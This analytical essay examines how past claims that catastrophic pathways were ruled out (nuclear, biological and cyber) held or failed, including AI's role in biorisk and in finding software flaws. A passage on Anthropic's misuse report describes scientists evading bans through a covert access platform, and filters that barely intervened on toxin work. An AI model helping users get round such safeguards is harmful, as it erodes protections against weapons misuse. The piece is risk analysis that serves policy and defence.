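The strength of the case before the Trinity test is less clear. Wellerstein thinks the earlier reasoning was probably similar, but he has not seen the unpublished 1943 report. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the scientists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein reads this partly as rhetoric, since Teller was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe by comparison. Ord objects that secrecy prevented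 outside review of the calculation, and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe. He adds that Los Alamos badly miscalculated the yield of its Castle Bravo test in 1954.

These are fair criticisms of the decision to go ahead in 1945, but the conclusion itself has only become stronger since then. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used an accelerator built for the purpose to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. According to the 2026 post, the true figure is probably no more than half the assumed one, which would roughly double the smallest safety factor, to about 3.2.

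Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, he compared the material around an exploding bomb with the centres of ordinary stars. The stars are much hotter, so nuclear reactions must be less frequent near the bomb than in the stars. This argument does not depend on the safety factor, so a mistake in one calculation would not necessarily undermine the other.

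In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, asked what it would take to make the planet burn. They found that it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and oceans with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they have now. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons. Presenting a rule-out this way is useful because readers can see how far the world is from the conditions in which the rule-out would fail.

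People still quote a chance of three in a million that the first bomb would destroy the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the Manhattan Project. Bethe rejected it, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but in 1945 the people deciding whether to go ahead also had to consider the probability that the physicists had made a mistake.

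### A design without the material

After the war, many people believed the bomb depended on a secret that a spy could pass on in a few pages. In 1964, managers at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how much protection secrecy gave. They asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources, and kept them away from classified work. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, three physicists working part-time produced a credible design in about three years. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that it would have produced an explosion on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

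Nobody built the weapon, so the finding depends on expert judgement of a paper design. The physicists were also unusually able and had access to Livermore's computers. James Frank, who edited the report on the experiment, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. The experiment still shows that secrecy was a weak barrier against a government with a few good scientists, but it does not show that anyone with access to the public literature could design a bomb.

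Material was a much stronger barrier. In the experiment's own costings, plutonium production was the major expense, requiring industrial plants and several hundred staff. In the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012), Wellerstein similarly warns against treating a paper design as a bomb, since producing the material and assembling a device are far harder. Groves had a point that blueprints were only a small part of what the Soviets needed, but he wrongly thought their industry could not supply the rest.

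### Why control of fissile material has lasted

Groves tried to control uranium ore, but as Ord notes, uranium is so abundant in low-grade ore that nobody could have controlled the supply in the long run. Weapon-usable material is easier to control because governments have to produce it in facilities that inspectors can watch. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that uranium bombs need, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is slow and expensive. That work took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then separated in a chemical plant.

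Part of this barrier is a law of nature, since a fission bomb needs fissile material and nobody has found a substitute. The cost of making the material depends on engineering, and it has already fallen. Wartime teams gave up on using centrifuges to separate uranium. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor innovations, and the machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A rule-out that relied on the wartime cost of separation would have been out of date within a few years.

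Fissile material is no longer scarce either. At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,810 tonnes, of which about 1,240 were highly enriched uranium and 570 were separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Most would-be bomb-makers are stopped because governments own or control nearly all of this material and have strong reasons not to let others have it. Governments guard it, keep accounts of it and restrict trade in the equipment for making more. Groves understood in 1945 that relying on ore alone would not be enough. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, he told a Senate committee that control would need "inspectors who can go everywhere".

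These controls need constant upkeep. Several governments send declarations of their civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Britain's latest declaration covers 140.9 tonnes, including plutonium it stores for other countries. China's latest showed 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) notes that by March 2026 China had not submitted its reports for 2017 to 2024. Without them, outsiders are less able to tell whether China has moved civilian plutonium into weapons, though the missing reports are not evidence that it has.

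Suppliers can also attach conditions. IPFM reports that China cannot use the material from two of its reactors for military purposes, because the reactors depend on Russian fuel and technology. It also says that China may use its own fuel for later reloads. Anyone relying on the Russian condition would then need to check how much of it still applied.

Outsiders now have less information to check. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

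The barrier is therefore strongest against a small group with no government behind it, which could neither build such plants unnoticed nor easily get material from those who guard it. It is much weaker against a government willing to spend heavily for years. Anyone who rules out a pathway on the basis of fissile material should specify which of these actors the claim covers, and should withdraw it if the controls lapse.

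### Why some limits held

The claims that failed were all broader than their evidence justified. Rutherford had evidence about proton beams, the CIA had old surveys of ore, and the State Department had information about heavy water. Each was a reasonable guide to one route but not to every route, and in each case someone found another within a few years.

Steury argues that the estimates of the Soviet programme were also weak because the analysts took the American programme as their model for how long a bomb should take. That model left out spying, the help of German scientists and what he calls the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb would work. It also led the analysts to ask whether the Soviets could repeat what the Americans had done, when the Soviets only had to find a way that worked for them.

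The risk of igniting the atmosphere, by contrast, involved no opponent. Los Alamos had to consider only how nitrogen behaves when it gets hot, whereas a weapons program that meets an obstacle can look for better ore or switch to graphite. A calculation from natural law can therefore come close to ruling out an accidental pathway, but the same kind of calculation about an opponent usually rules out only the routes the analyst has thought of. To rule out a deliberate pathway, the limit has to apply to something every route needs. Fissile material meets that condition for nuclear weapons, but the barrier lasts only as long as governments keep guarding the material.

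## Arguments from missing skill: the biosecurity record

Governments cannot count and guard dangerous microbes as they do plutonium, because microbes reproduce and many dangerous ones live in the wild. People who think a biological catastrophe is unlikely therefore tend to argue that very few people have the expertise to turn microbes into a weapon. But someone who lacks that expertise may learn it, hire a person who has it or buy a machine that does the work.

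### The case that skill is the barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, made the fullest version of this argument in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The argument relies on tacit knowledge, or know-how gained by practice. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, while a beginner with the same recipe may ruin several loaves before learning what to feel for. Microbes are harder to work with than dough. They react to their surroundings and to handling, and so behave unpredictably, according to the publisher's summary reproduced by SAU Tech's bookshop.

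Teams hold much of this knowledge, and no single member has all of it. George Mason University (2024), introducing an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, traces much of the difficulty to the way scientists share practices and learn from one another. A secret programme hinders this by restricting whom its scientists may talk to. Civilian expertise doesn't transfer easily either. Someone who understands the peaceful uses of a microbe well may still not know how to make a weapon from it.

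Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew these conclusions from the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and found that programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, regardless of spending. Scholars in a roundtable on the book for ISSF, a forum on international security, agreed that its empirical work was outstanding.

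Aum had money, laboratories and a virologist, Seiichi Endo, who had studied at Kyoto University and joined in 1987. According to Undark's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, the sect tried to obtain Ebola virus and apparently failed. It also released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, with no known deaths. It then turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 Endo helped carry out the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people. The biological failures support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case, but the sect still committed mass murder with nerve gas.

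Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, argued that intelligence analysts habitually overlook this barrier. According to Patel's write-up of her October 2013 talk, Vogel said that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge, which people can write down, and forget tacit knowledge. Georgia Tech's *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"* lists her cases, including the mobile weapons laboratories that American officials wrongly believed Iraq had.

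Missing skill may also explain why large biological attacks have been so rare. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalled that when he lectured on how easily someone could make such weapons, the audience almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack. He had never been satisfied with his own answer, and he found a better one in the book. But there is at least one other possible explanation, which is that people who have the skill don't want to attack. The record of attacks alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they predict different things if the skill becomes common.

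One of the programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied did overcome the barrier. The Soviet Union made biological weapons on a large scale, and an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. "Rarely achieving the expected results" is a fair description, but the programmes' sponsors were very ambitious, and a weapon that fell short of their expectations could still kill a great many people. Her work is strong evidence against the idea that a small group could easily build a biological weapon, but much weaker evidence that a government would fail to build one over decades.

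### Poliovirus and horsepox

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had made infectious poliovirus without starting from an existing virus. Wimmer said he wanted to put society "on notice" that this was possible. Weiss's *Washington Post* article, *Polio-Causing Virus Created in N.Y. Lab*, reports that several scientists, including the genome researcher Craig Venter, played the work down as a minor advance. Venter also called it irresponsible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 2.0* records that some critics in the media called it a stunt.

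These complaints are hard to reconcile, because if the work was only a small step, many other laboratories could already have taken it, and most of the danger existed before Wimmer published. Some of the experts Weiss consulted believed that many molecular biologists had the necessary skill.

The experts were more reassuring about smallpox, whose genetic code is about 26 times as long as polio's. They expected it to be far harder to make, but several told Weiss they would no longer call the task impossible. This was a sensible way to retreat from a rule-out, because they dropped the claim of impossibility as soon as there was evidence against it and kept the claim of difficulty, which the evidence still supported.

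The remaining difficulty lasted about 14 years. In November 2016 the Canadian virologist David Evans told a World Health Organization committee that he and a colleague had re-created horsepox, a close relative of smallpox that is harmless to people and probably extinct in nature. The news became public in 2017. Even Seth Lederman, whose company paid for the work in the hope of a better vaccine, had thought success "so unlikely", according to WGBH's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018). The German virologist Gerd Sutter, quoted in Axios' *Scientists piece together extinct poxvirus* (2017), had no doubt that the same could be done with smallpox.

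Specialists still disagree about how much skill the work took. The WHO reported that it "did not require exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills", or much money or time. Evans told Undark that it "takes a tremendous amount of technical skill". Both may be right, since a task can take great skill and still be something any competent specialist can do. The WHO's judgement matters more for assessing the risk from trained virologists, and Evans's matters more for the risk from amateurs.

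The next dispute was about how many people have the necessary skills. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, estimated that roughly 30,000 scientists worldwide could build a pandemic influenza virus if they had the genetic material. The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that there are thousands of virologists "but far fewer with these skills". Zach Adelman, a biologist at Texas A&M University, accepted that one dedicated person might manage it undetected, but said the work would need substantial resources even in ideal circumstances.

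The formula that adds up independent routes to a catastrophe can also add up independent attackers, and it shows how much depends on this number. If each of N skilled people has a chance q of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is

P(attempt) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose q is one in 100,000. With 30,000 skilled people, the chance of an attempt is about 26% a year. With 1,000, it is about 1%. Rasmussen's objection therefore matters a lot, but so does q, which nobody has measured. An attempt can also fail. Milton Leitenberg, who has worked on biological weapons since the 1960s, called Esvelt's warnings "unbelievably exaggerated" and pointed out that real bioterrorists "still haven't made a single thing". That is evidence that q, the chance of success or both have been low so far, but it is weaker evidence about a future with many more skilled people.

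### Whether language models can supply the skill

AI systems could make N larger by teaching people what they would otherwise have to learn in the lab. An early official assessment, published by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in January 2024, concluded that language models did not "at this time" significantly increase the risk, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached a similar conclusion in December about the models then publicly available. It added that information alone does not cause harm, because someone must still physically make and release a biological agent.

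A month later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. Models were improving so quickly on tests of biological knowledge that it had become harder to rule out large-scale risks from the next ones.

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that safety assessments underestimated the danger because they wrongly assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They also thought that existing tests missed the help models could give to people who already had some skill.

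Brent and McKelvey based their case against the assumption partly on people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives for his 2011 attack. They also pointed to scientists' efforts to document laboratory work in detail, and argued that words could convey the elements of success. They then put questions to three leading models of 2024 and judged that these could accurately guide a user through re-creating poliovirus.

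The sceptics' best replies predate the paper. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had already argued that AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. The point in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* about the rest of the chain also applies, since accurately describing a task is not the same as completing it. The Norwegian case is also a weak analogy because it involves explosives, and chemicals behave far more predictably than the living organisms on which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley based her argument.

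Still, Brent and McKelvey weakened the assumption without refuting it. People use "tacit" for two kinds of knowledge. Some of it, like the feel of dough, may be nearly impossible to put into words. The rest is merely unwritten, because experts never thought it worth recording or told it only to colleagues. A beginner can get much of this unwritten knowledge by asking a patient adviser who is available at every step. Uplift trials in which people do the lab work are the most direct way to measure how much of the barrier comes from each kind.

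### What AI could not design in March 2025

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, made a more specific negative judgement about a different sort of AI. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), their expert committee assessed specialised tools trained on biological data. It found that these tools could redesign toxins, though the resulting harm would probably be local. They could model only narrow features related to the severity of the disease a microbe causes. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

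Six months later, researchers posted a preprint describing viruses that an AI model had designed. *Science* published the work in 2026. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo noted that the model had generated thousands of genomes. The team tested about 300 in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

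The committee had written "a virus", without restricting the claim to viruses that infect people or defining how novel the design had to be. A reader who took that sentence at face value in March 2025 would have been surprised in September. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the designed viruses were more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages. A defender of the committee could object that they were therefore not really new, but the committee's claim set no such threshold. The statement about datasets also turned out to be too broad, since the researchers had trained their model on the genomes of natural bacteriophages.

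The committee's more important conclusions still held. It was worried about epidemics, and a virus that infects a gut bacterium is very different from one that spreads between people. The committee had said that tools were poor at predicting how a virus causes disease and how it spreads, and the bacteriophage work did not test either ability. The researchers had also kept viruses that infect plants and animals out of the training data. Skilled people still had to build and test the candidates, about 95% of which failed.

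For this reason, García Ojalvo thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models. He doubted that future versions would improve dramatically, because the available data would remain limited. Víctor de Lorenzo, another of the scientists consulted, was more concerned about what would happen if others extended the technique to viruses that infect complex organisms. The RAND engineer Allison Berke told Scientific American that nobody knows how fast the ability will grow after its first signs appear, or whether full capability might follow within six months or a year. Her uncertainty seems the better guide, because the committee's broadest claim had held only briefly.

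In its National Academies report, the committee acknowledged a "distinct lack of empirical data" and listed developments that should prompt a new assessment, which made its mistake less damaging. One was an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one able to copy itself. People can argue about whether 16 successes in 300 count as predictable, but anyone following the committee's advice would have known in September 2025 that the question needed another look.

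### Trained scientists who tried

The argument that amateurs who want to cause harm lack the skill is usually paired with the assumption that experts who have the skill don't want to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) bears on that assumption. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Anthropic's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons.

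In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute carry out research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

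In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a bird flu project. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to weak ones, which the company judged had given only limited, mostly clerical help. A third user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The filters hardly intervened in the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

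Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether the military institute's research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, but the published evidence does not establish that. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) is more careful, repeating Anthropic's statement that these were working scientists whose intentions the company did not know.

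Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. The National (2026) quotes an X user complaining that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify, and mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their products are. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for secrecy, since naming innocent researchers could endanger them. But it also chose the cases, which it describes as the most notable and novel it has found. A broader search gives a better sense of proportion, because when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with the state institutions of adversary countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

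David Stiefel concluded in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that the debate is "no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI". This is right if misuse means breaking a company's rules to get help with risky biology, but not yet if it means building a weapon. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern support significant dual-use research (work with both peaceful and harmful uses), not as a sign of an imminent attack.

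Even so, the cases show that some skilled people do want AI's help with dangerous research, and that some will hide who they are to get it. An assessment limited to whether a model can turn a novice into an expert misses these people, who need far less help.

### Putting a claim about missing skill to the test

An argument from missing skill has to specify who lacks the skill. The evidence from Aum and the state programmes still makes the argument fairly strong for a lone amateur. It is weak for a trained virologist, who already has at least part of the skill, and weaker still for a government. For the last two, most of the reassurance has to come from their intentions, and anyone relying on those intentions should say so.

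The next question is whether the actor can hire people with the skill. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. An employer who can deceive experts does not need to find experts who want to kill people. It is therefore risky to multiply a small chance of skill by a small chance of malice, because doing so assumes that one person must have both.

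Teaching and automation work more slowly, but their effects don't reverse. Universities train new virologists every year, and people rarely forget a method once it is routine. The National Academies committee said automated laboratories could lower the barrier of physical production. By November 2026, the Congressional Research Service was describing laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. Anyone who ruled out a pathway in 2014 because it required manual skill should now check which steps still require it.

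It is also hard to notice when an actor acquires the skill. Expertise leaves no stockpile for inspectors to weigh, as plutonium does, and a scientist learning to do something dangerous may look exactly like one learning to make a vaccine. Governments can monitor some of the things a skilled person would need. On 5 November 2026 the White House announced that everyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic genetic material from certified suppliers, which have to check both the customer and the order. Such checks need regular updating. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI-designed toxins could get past the checks then in use, and suppliers needed software patches.

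AI companies can now see things that governments cannot, but only by accident and only on their own systems. In the last of Anthropic's five cases, a researcher in a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in official progress reports. Anthropic found out because the researcher was using Claude to write the reports.

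## Arguments from stronger defence: the cybersecurity record

A common reassurance about cyberattacks is that defenders will find and repair the dangerous flaws first. Few people argue that attackers lack skill, because criminals and spies break into computers every day. Anyone who rules out a pathway because of stronger defence is predicting that defenders will stay ahead of attackers, and must say for how long.

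### The case for the defenders

At its best, the argument is strong. A company that writes a program has its source code, the readable text from which engineers build it, while attackers often have only the finished product. The company can test the program before anyone else sees it. When it finds a flaw, it can send every user a patch, an update that fixes it. A phone maker can repair millions of phones this way in a few days, whereas a carmaker with faulty brakes has to get each car back to a garage. Defenders can also use the same AI models as attackers, and sometimes get them earlier, because a model's developer chooses who tries it first.

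Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defence. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has N flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders immediately repair whatever they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed, so on average they have

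usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent 10% chance of finding any given one. On average, attackers will find 9 that defenders miss. That number rises to a maximum of 25 when the chance is 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Giving both sides better tools therefore makes the program less safe at first and safer later.

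Even the safe end of this curve may not be safe enough to rule out a catastrophe pathway. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, attackers still have a 63% chance of having at least one they can use, and they may need only one. At 99.9%, the chance is still almost 10%.

The pattern also does not hold everywhere. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender can start with an advantage and lose it by investing more, because the attacker's AI works partly by eroding the defender's AI, and a larger defensive investment gives it more to erode. Which effect is larger in practice is an empirical question, and the theory gives no reason to assume defenders win by default.

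### Conditions for a lasting advantage

The optimistic end of the calculation depends on four conditions:

- **Defenders have access first.** If attackers get equally good tools at the same time, they can use a flaw before anyone has written a patch.
- **Flaws are finite.** Repairs have to reduce the number that remain. They won't if programmers add new flaws as quickly as others remove old ones.
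- **Users install patches quickly.** On a machine that nobody updates, attackers who find 99 of the 100 flaws can use all 99.
- **Owners replace old systems.** Manufacturers eventually stop writing patches for old devices, many of which stay in use for years.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that all of these arguments assume companies will pay for defence. If only the attackers invest, it hardly matters who would have won if both sides had invested.

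*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences before someone detects them. In this model, if the defenders become slightly slower relative to the attackers, it helps the attackers as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can compensate by increasing the number of defences proportionately. They can also slow the attackers down, for instance by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

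### Flaws that vendors called theoretical

In the 1990s, the American hacker group L0pht quoted Microsoft on its website: "That vulnerability is completely theoretical." L0pht put its own slogan underneath, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992." In *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, Jericho (2017) pieced together the story from members' memories. A Microsoft spokesperson had dismissed a flaw, and L0pht had responded by writing a working attack. The details are uncertain because nobody could establish which flaw it was.

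A similar dispute over the email program Sendmail left a written trace. A L0pht member known as Mudge published an attack on it with a note saying that Eric Allman, Sendmail's author, had told him in person that the version contained no such flaws.

When a vendor called a flaw theoretical, it usually meant that nobody had shown the vendor a working attack. This is a null result, and a weak one if the vendor has hardly looked for an attack. As defenders, these vendors had the advantage of first access to their own code, but they left much of the searching to outsiders.

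Vendors had some excuse, since they could not repair everything at once and attackers never use many of the flaws that researchers report. But a vendor who says that an attack needs an unlikely coincidence should also consider how often an attacker can try, because a program that makes thousands of attempts an hour may soon succeed. Jericho quotes one such claim, a later response from the security company Symantec that "the stars need to be aligned" for one flaw to matter.

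In 1998 seven members of L0pht told a US Senate panel that any one of them could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The senators took this seriously, and one said they would have to do something about it. The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) calls what followed "a tragedy of missed opportunity".

### Stuxnet and the disconnected network

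Operators of factories and power stations long relied on the simpler defence of keeping their control systems off the internet. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on removable drives, so one person carrying an infected drive inside was enough.

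The first-access condition failed here. Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, knew of several flaws in Windows before Microsoft did, so operators had no patches to install. Disconnecting a machine also makes the patching condition harder to meet, because someone has to bring in updates by hand.

Isolation was still useful, because Stuxnet took far more money, expertise and intelligence about the target than most attackers have. The claim that ordinary criminals cannot reach a disconnected network held up fairly well, even though Stuxnet showed that such a network is not safe.

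### AI that finds flaws

Software maintainers at first had good reason to doubt language models. In January 2024 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, complained about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. By autumn 2025 he was praising researchers whose AI tools had led to dozens of fixes. Within another year, OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level.

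Maintainers still receive false reports. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) counts 15 published flaws between 1 July and 21 October, and more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Such reports burden maintainers but are poor evidence that AI cannot find serious flaws, because careless users with weak models produce most of their false reports long before skilled teams have shown what a better model can do.

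Some developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic, for example, gave them early access to its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Glasswing. *For the first time in 30 years*, a blog post by the security company Upwind, welcomes this as a reversal of the usual order, in which attackers get new technology first. But it reports that researchers at AISLE soon reproduced some of the model's best-known finds with much smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A flaw is easier to find after someone else has announced it, so the small models were not necessarily as good as Mythos, but attackers can learn from announcements too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more broadly that work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks and shift the balance between attack and defence unpredictably.

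### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and anyone can read its source code. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing the code. It found 27 issues, 17 of which affected security. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code.

While fixing one of those issues, a PHP developer noticed signs of a deeper problem. The security team could imagine an attack but found no way to carry one out. Every fix it considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. Because the team made decisions by consensus and no known attack made this one urgent, the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure". As in the 1990s, a defender had put off fixing a flaw because it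 seemed theoretical.

On 11 August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with AI, reported an attack that exploited the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same flaw that day. Both finders were defenders, which is encouraging, but the coincidence also suggests that once tools are good enough, several groups may find a flaw at about the same time, and some of them may be hostile.

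The Foundation made the repair its top priority. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, it planned to get fixes to the companies with the most servers before publishing them for everyone else. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the public patches came out the next day.

Defenders had the patches ready before most, but not all, attackers knew of the flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, so the leak on the 20th cannot explain those attempts. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

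The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real target. The security group Unit 42 had withdrawn a statement linking a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running count from the company's decoys, showed 209,276 attempts and two successes by 28 October, with both successes by the same attacker.

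That same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. The claim of "no successful attacks" had lasted only two days, though "no mass exploitation" was still a fair description at the end of October.

The defenders deserve part of the credit for the good outcome. Whittaker thinks the private distribution of patches probably prevented many break-ins. But he also writes, "We got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria found that none of the attack programs circulating publicly seemed to work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working ones and kept them private. To the extent that PHP was protected by attackers' lack of skill, which better AI could supply, the episode is weaker evidence for defender advantage than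 it first appears.

The other conditions held only in part. Two days after the emergency patches, the PHP project warned of another flaw, which it considered an unlikely risk because it affected only unusual configurations. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that the project left the repair for its next routine release. A month later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described a further flaw that reopened the original route. These discoveries show that patching a flaw doesn't necessarily close the pathway, though they don't prove that the supply of flaws is endless.

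Patching was uneven too. Developers had also written patches for several old versions of PHP, but the threat tracker OffSeq reported that millions of servers remained vulnerable. Sanabria noted that PHP is also inside twelve-year-old home routers and many office appliances. He considered these a low risk as long as owners kept them away from untrusted networks. That advice is sensible, but it relies on owners knowing that the devices contain PHP.

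There were also few defenders. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. A large share of the web depended on whether they could work through weekends.

### How long a head start lasts

The most capable closed models run on their developers' computers, where the developers can block dangerous requests or ban an attacker. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The time it takes open-weight models to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders can rely on restricted access.

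In an estimate dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The PHP developers released a public patch 71 days after the report of a working attack. Users then need time to install it. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were already known to be using. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day they get a new model, need 71 days to write the patch, and then halve the number of unpatched machines every 55 days. When open-weight models catch up after six and a half months, about a fifth of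 the machines are still vulnerable. If they catch up after only four months, about half the machines are still vulnerable.

These figures are rough. Large hosts got the PHP patches early, and many phones and browsers update themselves within days, but defenders rarely find a flaw on the first day, and the last machines usually take much longer to patch than the first. Even on fairly generous assumptions, the head start is long enough to protect only well-run systems.

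Publishing a patch can also end the head start early, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. In a report of 29 October, summarised by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the code but not yet sent the updates to users. For a flaw like this, defenders have only the time between publishing the repair and installing it, so the months by which open-weight models trail in finding flaws unaided offer little protection.

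### Two readings of 2026

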